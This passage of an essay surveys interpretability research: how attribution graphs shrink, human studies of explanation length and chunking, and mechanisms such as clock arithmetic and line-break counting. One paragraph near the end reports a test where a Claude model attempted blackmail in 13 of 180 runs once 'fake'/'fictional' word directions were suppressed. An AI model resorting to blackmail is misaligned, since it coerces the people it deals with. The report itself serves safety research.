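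That conclusion supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, but part of the graph's size may come from the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the replacement model had split the job among many narrower features. Larger replacement models, which reproduce the original more accurately, seemed to split it even further. If the original model uses one mechanism to say "during" in all these contexts, the graph has more parts than the mechanism, and grouping the features would make the graph more accurate. If the model uses a different mechanism in each context, a single label would hide the difference.

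### Simplified accounts on new inputs

The same uncertainty affects any explanation that researchers fit to familiar examples. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well simplified versions of small models matched the originals on new inputs. One task was to close brackets. After "([", the next closing bracket has to be "]". The researchers trained two-layer networks on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

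To choose the right type of closing bracket, the network's second layer looks back for the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing lists of numbers that represent the brackets. Friedman and colleagues kept only the four dimensions along which these lists varied most. The simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly every time on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often disagreed with it on unfamiliar ones, where the original remained almost perfect. Somebody who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to fail on those arrangements.

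The simplified lists seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lose finer distinctions. That would be enough for a sequence with open brackets at depths 1 and 2, but not for one where the network has to tell depth 3 from depth 5. In a different simplification, the researchers forced the second layer to look at a single bracket. This version did slightly better than the original network on very deep nesting, so a reader relying on it would have trusted the original too much.

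They found a similar problem in four-layer models trained on Java code. After they simplified one attention head, the model's predictions for words that had already appeared in the code matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in other programming languages. This head seemed to copy repeated words, much as the "Zelda Marsh" circuit does. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, perhaps because nearby text is enough to predict them.

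One possible reason is that the most prominent patterns in a model's activity are not always the most important. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network. When researchers kept only two dimensions of the network's activity, it still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a harder one until they kept at least four dimensions.

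Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They warn that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger failures. Their results do not test attribution graphs directly, since pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on an answer rather than the dimensions that vary most. But a node with no influence on one prompt may be decisive on another, and a pruned graph does not show which nodes those are.

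Sun and Toneva's 2026 work gives more hope that one account can cover several models. Their method compares the internal activity of two models to judge whether they use the same mechanism, and nobody has to describe that mechanism first. They first tested it on 600 small networks that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with different sorting procedures had an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks.

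Sun and Toneva used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The Pythia models appeared to share one mechanism for this task, and the GPT-2 models another. Researchers could therefore study the task in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters instead of one with 2.8 billion. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work which found that larger models use more components for the task even when the mechanism is the same. A short explanation can therefore remain correct as a model grows, but it leaves out more detail. This evidence comes from one narrow task whose mechanism researchers already knew, so we can infer little from it about behaviour that nobody has explained.

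### What would settle the question

The published graph scores show how much influence a smaller graph loses, but not how much worse its predictions become. A decisive experiment would measure those predictions on randomly chosen prompts, not just the ones that produced a clear story. Researchers would build accounts of each mechanism with four groups, then eight, 16, 32 and so on, and use each account to predict the results of swaps in the original model on prompts they had not used to build that account. They would also make the same predictions from the full graph, to separate the loss caused by shrinking from the faults of the replacement model.

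If the full graph predicted 90% of the swaps correctly and the four-group accounts predicted 88%, shrinking the graph would lose very little accuracy, and Olah's hope would have strong support. If the four-group accounts predicted only 50% and the score kept rising up to hundreds of groups, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about the mechanisms in that sample. If even the full graph predicted only 50%, the tools would be too poor to settle the question.

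The sample would also have to include models with faults that another team had planted and kept secret, because a four-group account could predict 88% of ordinary swaps and still miss every planted fault.

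## How well people use explanations as they grow

An explanation that researchers have shrunk can stay accurate but still have too many parts for a reader to keep in mind while working out an answer. Halford's team measured this limit with fictitious variables. Other researchers have tested people on explanations of models. Most measured how well readers could predict the model's output, and some varied how much the explanation contained.

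### Longer rules and new terms

The most direct test of length comes from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They told participants that a machine had learned which foods, or in another version which medicines, suited various aliens. Nobody could answer from prior knowledge of aliens, so participants had to use the machine's rules. The researchers had written these by hand to resemble rules that a learning program might produce. Participants answered three types of question:

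- **Simulation.** Choose a food that will satisfy this alien.
- **Verification.** Say whether a suggested meal will satisfy it.
- **Counterfactual.** Say whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien's situation changed.

One group of participants saw rules of two, five or ten lines, with two or five foods or medicines listed in each line. A second group saw rules in which the same condition appeared two to five times. A third group saw rules with one, three or five new concepts, each a recurring combination of conditions. For example, if the combination is "calm or nodding", the rules can spell it out each time, as in "if the alien is calm or nodding and it is raining, serve grains", or they can first define "settled" as "calm or nodding" and then say "if the alien is settled and it is raining, serve grains".

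The researchers estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |

Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of length passed the researchers' strict statistical test in only one of the two versions.

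None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but the type of question did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably coped with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower.

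The accuracy result is also weaker than it looks because the researchers analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited. They excluded those who failed the practice questions, mainly to remove people rushing through for the payment. But this may also have removed people who found even the practice rules too hard, who would have been the most likely to make mistakes as the rules grew.

Chunking may still help people use explanations, even though naming concepts slowed participants down. Lage and colleagues call the new concepts "cognitive chunks", but their participants were seeing each term for the first time and had not yet learned it as a chunk. Every question was also about a different alien. To use a named concept, participants had to find its definition and then the rule, whereas a spelled-out concept needed only one line. Each name appeared just twice in the rules, so defining it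 saved little reading. Participants also needed every concept to reach the answer, so they couldn't use the names to skip irrelevant ones.

A label therefore slows the reader at first and may save time only with repeated use, and the participants in this study had a single session. This matters for supernodes, because researchers usually group and label features separately for each prompt. The reader of one attribution graph has to learn seven or eight new labels and may never see them again. If the same labels appeared on hundreds of graphs, they might become real chunks, as running times did over months for the student who memorised digits.

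### Seeing the workings

Seeing a model's workings can also distract people from the case they are judging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added the results. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

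Seeing the weights helped people predict the two-input model. In the first experiment, the published statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups, a large effect. But people who saw all eight weights predicted the model less accurately than any other group, including people who saw no weights. They also made the worst estimates of the actual prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. People who saw no weights could still learn from ten practice apartments roughly what the model would predict, and relying on that impression may have worked better than trying to combine eight numbers.

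The researchers then tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, even when an apartment had too many bathrooms for its number of bedrooms. It therefore greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, one such apartment had only 350 square feet, so each bathroom added as much to the price as all the floor area.

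People who saw the weights corrected these prices less than people who didn't. The difference was about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in the first, second and fourth experiments. It disappeared in the third, where participants had estimated every price before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth when participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

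Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people. However, the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, and two weights fit easily in working memory. The weights may instead have distracted people from the apartment. If so, a short explanation can cause the same problem as a long one.

The remedies are easy to apply when people are estimating apartment prices. They can make their own estimate first, or a program can warn them about unusual cases. Warnings are harder to provide for a language model, because somebody has to know what an unusual case looks like. A safety researcher who studies a graph of a harmless-looking prompt may also have no independent estimate to compare the graph with.

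### Adding more kinds of explanation

An explanation can also fail because it contains nothing people can use on a new case. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of small neural networks that estimated whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

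The design guarded against several ways of scoring well without understanding the network. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so students could not succeed by judging the review or the income themselves. They first studied examples without explanations and predicted the network's answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted its answers to the same new cases again. In a separate test, they predicted how the network would respond to an altered version of an input.

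LIME, which approximates the network near a single input with a short weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, give or take 9, from an average of about 71%. Another method, which compares the input with the most similar of a set of stored examples, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6, from about 63%. The other results were inconclusive. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons and used a 5% significance level, so chance alone would produce one significant result on average, and even these two results are somewhat uncertain.

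A method that combined four kinds of explanation gave students the most information, but its estimated benefit was only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on incomes. Both estimates were uncertain by about 10 points either way, so neither was distinguishable from zero, and the combination could have had a moderate benefit or done harm.

A short explanation may be easy to remember but not help people predict what a network will do. In one example, the network had classed a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and one method gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for that answer. The students then had to predict the network's answer when "teary" replaced that word and two other words also changed. The explanation didn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods were right.

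Some of the students also found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples once they could no longer look at them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by setting a test question after every two training examples. Participants guessed whether a model would class a hotel review as genuine or fake, then tried to lower the model's confidence by editing the review, and could watch the confidence change as they typed. During training, some also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's prediction.

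No type of highlight clearly helped people predict the model's output. For a simple model that gave each word a fixed weight, participants who had seen the weights predicted correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. The weights did help with editing. While the highlights were visible, participants' edits reduced the model's confidence by an average of 21 points, compared with 8 for the group without them. Once the highlights were gone, the averages were 9 and 6. Most of the benefit depended on being able to see the explanation, which suggests that people can do more with notes than tests from memory show.

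Arora and colleagues also tested BERT, a far more complicated model. Highlights calculated separately for each review did not help people manipulate it, but word weights from a simple model trained to imitate BERT did. The simple model was a cruder account of BERT, but it gave each word the same weight in every review, so participants had a better chance of learning the weights. An explanation's consistency may therefore matter as well as its detail.

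### Feeling that one understands

Asking people which explanations help them may not be a reliable way to find out. Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network had given its answer. The combined method was among the best rated, despite its small measured benefit. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 2.9-point drop to a 5.2-point rise in correct predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted success, although their data cannot rule out a modest link.

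Ratings in the alien study did match one objective measure, since people preferred the rules they could use quickly. But Lage and colleagues point out that the participants were online workers, who earned more per hour if they finished sooner. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input model's weights reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who saw neither the weights nor a simple model, but they did not follow it more closely.

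This gap is common in the wider literature. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. It found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well people did in tests such as predicting the model's output.

One experiment found that feeling and performance can even change in opposite directions. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people 15 puzzles each. Some people had verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable when somebody could have gone to the park, and others had to complete visual patterns. After answering each puzzle, participants saw an argument written by a language model and could change their answer. In five of the 15 puzzles, the argument was for a wrong answer.

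About half of the participants read the argument as organised text. The rest saw the same content as a graph, with short claims in boxes and lines showing support or objection, and could open and close branches and see the full text of any claim.

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacing a wrong argument's answer with the right one** | 13 points more often with graphs | 23 points less often with graphs |
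| **Satisfaction** | 0.76 lower with graphs | 0.74 higher with graphs |
| **Perceived effort** | 0.53 higher with graphs | 0.94 higher with graphs |

The benefit for verbal puzzles came from the hard ones, where people with graphs corrected wrong arguments 18 points more often. On easy verbal puzzles, graphs made no clear difference. So graphs can help when the reasoning is hard to keep track of, even though readers find them unpleasant. On visual puzzles, people with graphs also rejected more correct arguments, but they spent about 28 seconds on each puzzle instead of 37.

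Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the graph fits the task. In a verbal puzzle, the reader can compare the claim in each box with the text. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, so the reader has to go back and forth between the words and the picture. An attribution graph may be closer to the visual case, because a reader can't check the label "Texas" by looking at the model and needs examples or an intervention instead.

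The study did not vary the size of the graphs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit rises and then falls as a graph gains boxes, but they base this on complaints about branching. When they were designing the display, one volunteer proposed a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each, or 9 to 20 boxes in total. Most pruned attribution graphs have far more nodes.

The graphs also showed arguments rather than a model's internal computation. The language model wrote each argument to support an answer it had been given, even when that answer was wrong. The study measured how well people judge an argument, which a person could do perfectly without learning how the model works.

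### Experts, tools and time

A limited search found no controlled test of people using circuits or feature labels to predict a model's behavior, though there is plenty of related research. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders for language processing alone.

Several recent projects, including those of Patel and colleagues and Birardi and Paulo, instead try to make circuits easier to label. *ADAG* (2026) notes that a verified circuit still needs a lot of work before people can read it, and uses a language model to interpret the circuit and check the interpretation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores features by intruder detection, in which a judge has to spot the example that doesn't belong with the others. A high score shows that a feature's examples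 have something in common, but not that knowing about the feature helps anyone predict what the model will do.

Most participants in the existing experiments were online workers or students who spent between a few minutes and an hour and a half on hand-written rules, weighted sums or small networks. The results show how much worse such people do under a heavier load, but they cannot show the most that an expert could understand with good tools and several weeks.

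Some evidence suggests that experts can do much better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartments with too many bathrooms because they had read the model's weights and could see where it would go wrong. Seeing the same weights made their participants less likely to notice the mistake. The OpenAI researchers who studied sparse models likewise used a circuit to predict that the model would close too few brackets on long lists. But in both cases the experts had built the models and, as with the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, there was no comparison group.

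The swap experiment that would measure how much accuracy an explanation loses as it shrinks could also show the limit on what experts can use. A computer would first predict the results of the swaps from each explanation, ranging from four groups to 32. Interpretability researchers would then make the same predictions from the same explanations. The difference between the two scores would measure how much accuracy is lost because the reader is human, separately from what the explanation leaves out.

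The researchers would have several days, their own notes, and permission to run the model on anything except the test prompts. A comparison group would have the same time, examples and access to the model, but no explanation of it, since people can learn a lot about a model just by using it. Some researchers would also practise with the features for several weeks beforehand, to give the labels time to become chunks.

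The questions should vary in how many groups a person must consider at once, since notes help with many small steps but not with one large one. Some test prompts should also trigger a planted fault without warning, because the apartment experiments showed that an explanation can help people predict while making mistakes harder to notice.

Such a study need not be very large. Hase and Bansal had about four complete tests for each method and type of data, so their results were uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. Reducing that to about three points would take around nine times as many people, or 35 researchers per condition, and each researcher could take part in several conditions with different mechanisms.

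These invented scores show two possible outcomes for researchers who have had the extra training:

| Groups in the account | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer using the account** | 60% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| **Researchers, outcome A** | 59% | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| **Researchers, outcome B** | 59% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

In outcome A, the researchers use nearly everything in the largest account, so working memory slows them down but does not prevent them from understanding it. In outcome B, they do best with eight groups and do worse with more detail. The 88% would then be available only to a computer, and cutting the account to eight groups would help the reader despite making it less accurate.

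Outcome B would not show whether the obstacle was memory or something more ordinary, such as a confusing display. If the errors were mostly on questions that involved five or more groups jointly, and extra days and practice did not reduce them, the result would match the limit that Halford's team found. If the errors were spread evenly across the questions, or a better display removed them, people's actual limit would be higher than their scores suggest.

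## Whether models contain structure that cannot be grouped into familiar concepts

Readers could fail to understand an account with 32 groups because the groups take a long time to learn, or because some step in the model depends on many of them in combination. How often models contain such steps does not depend on the reader.

A step that depends on many features together can still be easy to follow. Suppose a model has 12 features, each on or off, and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are on. Somebody who knows the state of 11 features still can't tell the answer, because the twelfth can reverse it. But anyone can work it out by starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" for each feature that is on, keeping only one word in mind. A researcher who had never thought of odd and even numbers would see a table of 4,096 rows with no visible pattern. When a computation looks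 impossible to group, there may be no pattern, or the researcher may be missing the right concept.

### Addition on a clock

A real example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network built from the same kinds of components as a language model to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. As with the 12 features, knowing only one of the two numbers gives no information about the answer.

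The network has 512 neurons, and a table of 57,856 numbers sets how strongly each neuron promotes each of the 113 possible answers. The neurons' activity rises and falls in waves as the inputs increase, a pattern with no obvious connection to addition. Nanda and colleagues explained the waves by treating each input as a rotation.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows the method with small numbers. Each hour turns the hand by 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. The cosine of the angle gives the height of the hand's tip above the centre, and the sine gives its distance to the right:

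| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| **9 o'clock** | 0 | −1 |
| **5 o'clock** | −0.87 | 0.5 |

Two identities from school trigonometry turn these four values into the position of the hand for the sum:

- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

A hand whose tip is 0.5 up and 0.87 to the right points to 2. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

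- score of c = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

This equals the cosine of the angle between the hand and c. It is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock, which is directly opposite.

On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell apart reliably. The network therefore runs the calculation at five different speeds and adds up the scores. Adding one hand to the 12-hour clock that turns 150 degrees for each hour shows the benefit of this. The right answer then scores 2 in total, its neighbours score 0, and nothing else scores more than 1.

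Each of the five speeds mostly has its own neurons, so a person can study one speed at a time and relate only two inputs and a candidate answer. The table of 57,856 numbers reduces almost entirely to ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each speed.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with scores from the formula, its error on new sums fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Removing the five speeds reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the other speeds slightly improved its performance. The part of this network that the explanation leaves out was therefore mostly noise.

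Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, and at first it memorised them, answering those pairs perfectly but doing badly on the rest. The rotation mechanism formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, but accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed those answers, after about 10,000 passes through the data. Training removed them because it penalised large parameters, and without such a penalty accuracy on new pairs never jumped. A language model cannot discard most of its memorised facts in the same way, because no rule generates the names of capitals or the dates of battles. These facts take up a lot of space in the model, but people can study them one at a time.

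*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different network, trained to produce the answer as an image, also represented numbers as waves and combined them with the same trigonometric identities. However, the task does not require this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks that lacked attention added numbers without relying on the identities.

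### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned arithmetic from ordinary text. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit. They found a feature on the last-digit path that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5.

The final step combines the two results. If the rough path narrows the sum to 90 through 99 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the answer is 95. The rough path can therefore be quite inaccurate, as long as its range of ten consecutive numbers includes the sum.

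To test this account, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the last digit should change to 8 and the rough size should stay the same. The model answered 98.

People usually learn to do sums on paper by adding the last digits and carrying the one. The model's method is different but still easy to understand, because no step relates more than two or three things. The last-digit path amounts to a table of 100 combinations, which children learn by heart, and each entry makes sense without the others.

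Arithmetic may be unusually easy to interpret, though. Ameisen and colleagues could explain the addition of small numbers using connections that hold across all prompts. Elsewhere in the model, interference between features often made these connections harder to interpret than the graph of a single prompt.

### A curve in six dimensions

Text with lines of a fixed width, as in old emails and source code, is a more difficult case. To put the line break in the right place, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. It receives none of this information directly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

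Averaging the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a curve. The curve twists through many dimensions, but six of them capture 95% of the variation among the points.

Nobody can picture a curve in six dimensions, so the researchers drew it as two three-dimensional views. One looks like a spiral staircase, and the other twists in a more complicated way. A reader can picture either view but not the two combined, and points that seem to touch in one view may be far apart in the other. But the curve itself has only one dimension, so a reader who can't picture it can still say where the model is on it with a single number, the character count.

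The reader can also understand why the curve bends. If the model stored counts along a straight line, comparing the count with the width of a line of text would amount to multiplying them. A count of 45 at a width of 50 would give 2,250, and a count of 29 at a width of 80 would give 2,320, although the first leaves room for five characters and the second for 51. No threshold on the product could therefore identify when five characters are left. On a suitable curve, an attention head can instead shift every count forward by five characters, much like turning the hand of a clock, and check whether it lines up with the width. A count of 45 then matches a width of 50, and 75 matches 80. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this.

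One such head is not enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The model uses several heads with different shifts, and only their sum gives a precise distance to the end of the line. The model also builds the curve itself by adding heads together, which the researchers describe as the most complicated mechanism they studied. Five heads in the first layer each contribute something close to a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum. A person can examine each head and check the sum by computer, but probably cannot picture how the lines add up to the curve, just as a reader of a long proof may trust steps that they can check but not picture.

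The number of parts in this mechanism depends on how researchers describe it. The feature method divided the curve into ten overlapping stretches, each with its own feature, and the attribution graph showed many interactions among these features. The features and interactions are real, but one curve and one shift explain what they do. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of a fragmented description a "complexity tax". Some of the hundreds of nodes in other graphs may also be fragments of simpler structures that nobody has recognised.

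This structure was hard to recognise. The team first looked for the count along a straight line, and a prediction based on a single line was very accurate, even though the model does not store the count that way. The features gave better clues, but dozens of them seemed vaguely about line breaks until the team tested them on specially prepared text. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* found features that track position in other models too, but also found that automatic labels often missed their role in counting. A program could therefore label every feature correctly enough to pass the usual tests and still not give the reader the idea that connects them.

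Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to find an odd way to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model became much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that had a large effect were also associated with code.

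This success depended on knowing that the curve represents a number. The researchers could prepare text with any character count, average the results, and see how the activations changed from one count to the next. They warn that the approach becomes difficult for concepts with no obvious scale. Researchers could not prepare text with 150 evenly spaced degrees of sarcasm, for example, so a curve or surface that represented sarcasm might look like a mass of unrelated features.

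### Clearer, then stranger

In all three cases, people could understand the mechanism with ideas they already had, such as rotation or a table of digits. More capable models may use ideas that people don't have. Chris Olah illustrated this possibility for a talk in about 2017 with a graph that plots how easy models are to understand against how capable they are.

The graph starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. It then falls into what he called the valley of confused abstractions, where a model is complicated but too weak to form good concepts. A classifier at this stage might have a detector for a mixture of fur and grass because dogs often appear on lawns. The graph rises as models approach human ability, because their concepts become crisp and match human ones. It falls again beyond that point, as models form concepts increasingly alien to people.

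Olah has since asked people not to take the graph too seriously, describing it as a vague intuition that may or may not be true. He thought some models had become harder to understand and then easier as they improved, but said his observations were neither rigorous nor systematic. He also thought language models differed from vision models because superposition contributed more to the difficulty of understanding them.

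The best evidence for the rise comes from CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Olah told 80,000 Hours that one of its neurons responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Another responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name. Neuroscientists have found similar neurons in people, including one for Jennifer Aniston, but Olah's team had seen nothing so abstract in earlier vision models. Unlike those models, CLIP also learned from captions, so its clearer concepts may come from language rather than greater ability.

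In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues tested more systematically whether interpretability rises with scale. They showed people images that strongly activated one unit of a network and images that did not, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 120,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the most recent ones seemed harder.

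This is good evidence that single units don't become clearer as vision models improve. It is weaker evidence about the models' concepts, because a better model might have clearer concepts but spread each one over more units. Judging which image activates a unit is also much simpler than explaining how units work together.

The height of the graph could measure either the number of a model's abilities that researchers can explain or the share. Suppose they can explain 80 of a small model's 100 abilities and 2,000 of a large model's 10,000. The number is 25 times higher for the large model, but the share falls from 80% to 20%. Olah's optimism about crisp concepts could be right about the number but wrong about the share, which matters most for safety.

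There is little evidence about the last part of the graph, where concepts become alien. Grandmasters apparently learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, but the researchers had first discarded the many concepts an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn. The word "lack", which made Gemma's answers shorter for no reason people can see, may be a small example of an alien association.

### The part of a model that matches words

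Researchers can look for familiar concepts in a language model more directly by starting with words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say it. They calculated how a slight change in the activations at one layer affects the chance of the word, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. A word's direction can be active even if the model never says the word.

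For example, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

The researchers repeated this kind of swap on 50 prompts. It produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. That fits the rising part of Olah's graph, but the difference is only eight prompts (27 versus 35), and the researchers say they do not know how this structure changes with a model's size.

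At a typical point in the text, about 25 word directions are clearly active in the middle layers, but together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Similarly, only 6–7% of the variance in the activity that represents a single concept lies along word directions.

The other 90% of the variance may still be familiar to people, since variance measures how much the activations differ, not how important or strange the differences are. When the researchers swapped one concept for another using only the part that matches words, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the much larger remainder. They also found that features outside the word directions mostly deal with grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe even if the model does not represent them as words.

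Counting characters is one of these bookkeeping tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a text with fixed-width lines, no directions for numbers were active, and a swap that would turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number directions became active, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore seems to keep the count in one form for breaking lines and convert it into words only when a question requires it. The line-breaking form is well understood, at least in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it is the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found.

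The same division appeared when the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Much of what a model does well may not depend on the directions that represent words. The researchers suppressed the ten most active word directions at each point, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the strongest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero.

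People who read only the active words could therefore learn a lot about the model's reasoning but miss its habits. The words can reveal things that matter for safety. In a test that tempts the model into blackmail, directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar words, blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. But the researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer involves the word directions.

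The model also appears to group information in a way that people would recognise. The researchers gave it lists of 80 words and checked which words were active at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words it had already read were active at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list was active after the first few words, including animals the model had not yet reached. The researchers think the model was representing the category rather than recalling each animal. This resembles human chunking, but the model can also look back at earlier words, so it does not depend on such a small store.

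The researchers could not make sense of some of the active words. They suggest that these words could be noise, concepts with no single-word name, or "genuine content we are failing to recognize". The last possibility would be the alien structure in Olah's graph, but the researchers cannot distinguish it from the other two in this study, and they have not measured how often such words occur.

A list of familiar words doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a fact about spiders or from a story about a spider that bit eight people on the legs. The researchers think the model may organise its concepts in ways the list cannot show. If so, a person could recognise every item and still be unable to follow a step that combined ten of them.

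### Whether researchers have chosen the easy cases

A sceptic could reply that these mechanisms look simple because researchers chose simple tasks. People already had the concepts needed for modular addition and line breaking, and a short program could do either task. Nobody can write a short rule for whether an apology sounds sincere, so the mechanism for judging sincerity could be far harder to simplify.

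Researchers acknowledge parts of this criticism. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work on modular addition to other tasks, describes the wave analysis as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have "crisper mechanisms". This is sensible advice for learning how part of a model works, but following it makes the published successes a poor guide to the rest of the model. The Anthropic team that studied word directions likewise chose tasks where deliberate reasoning and habit were clearly different, and says it cannot predict which an arbitrary task will involve.

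However, choosing an easy task does not create the structure that researchers find. Nanda's network could have kept its memorised answers, and Gurnee's team was looking for a straight line when it found a curve. These cases show that trained networks can contain compact mechanisms that nobody designed, but not how common such mechanisms are.

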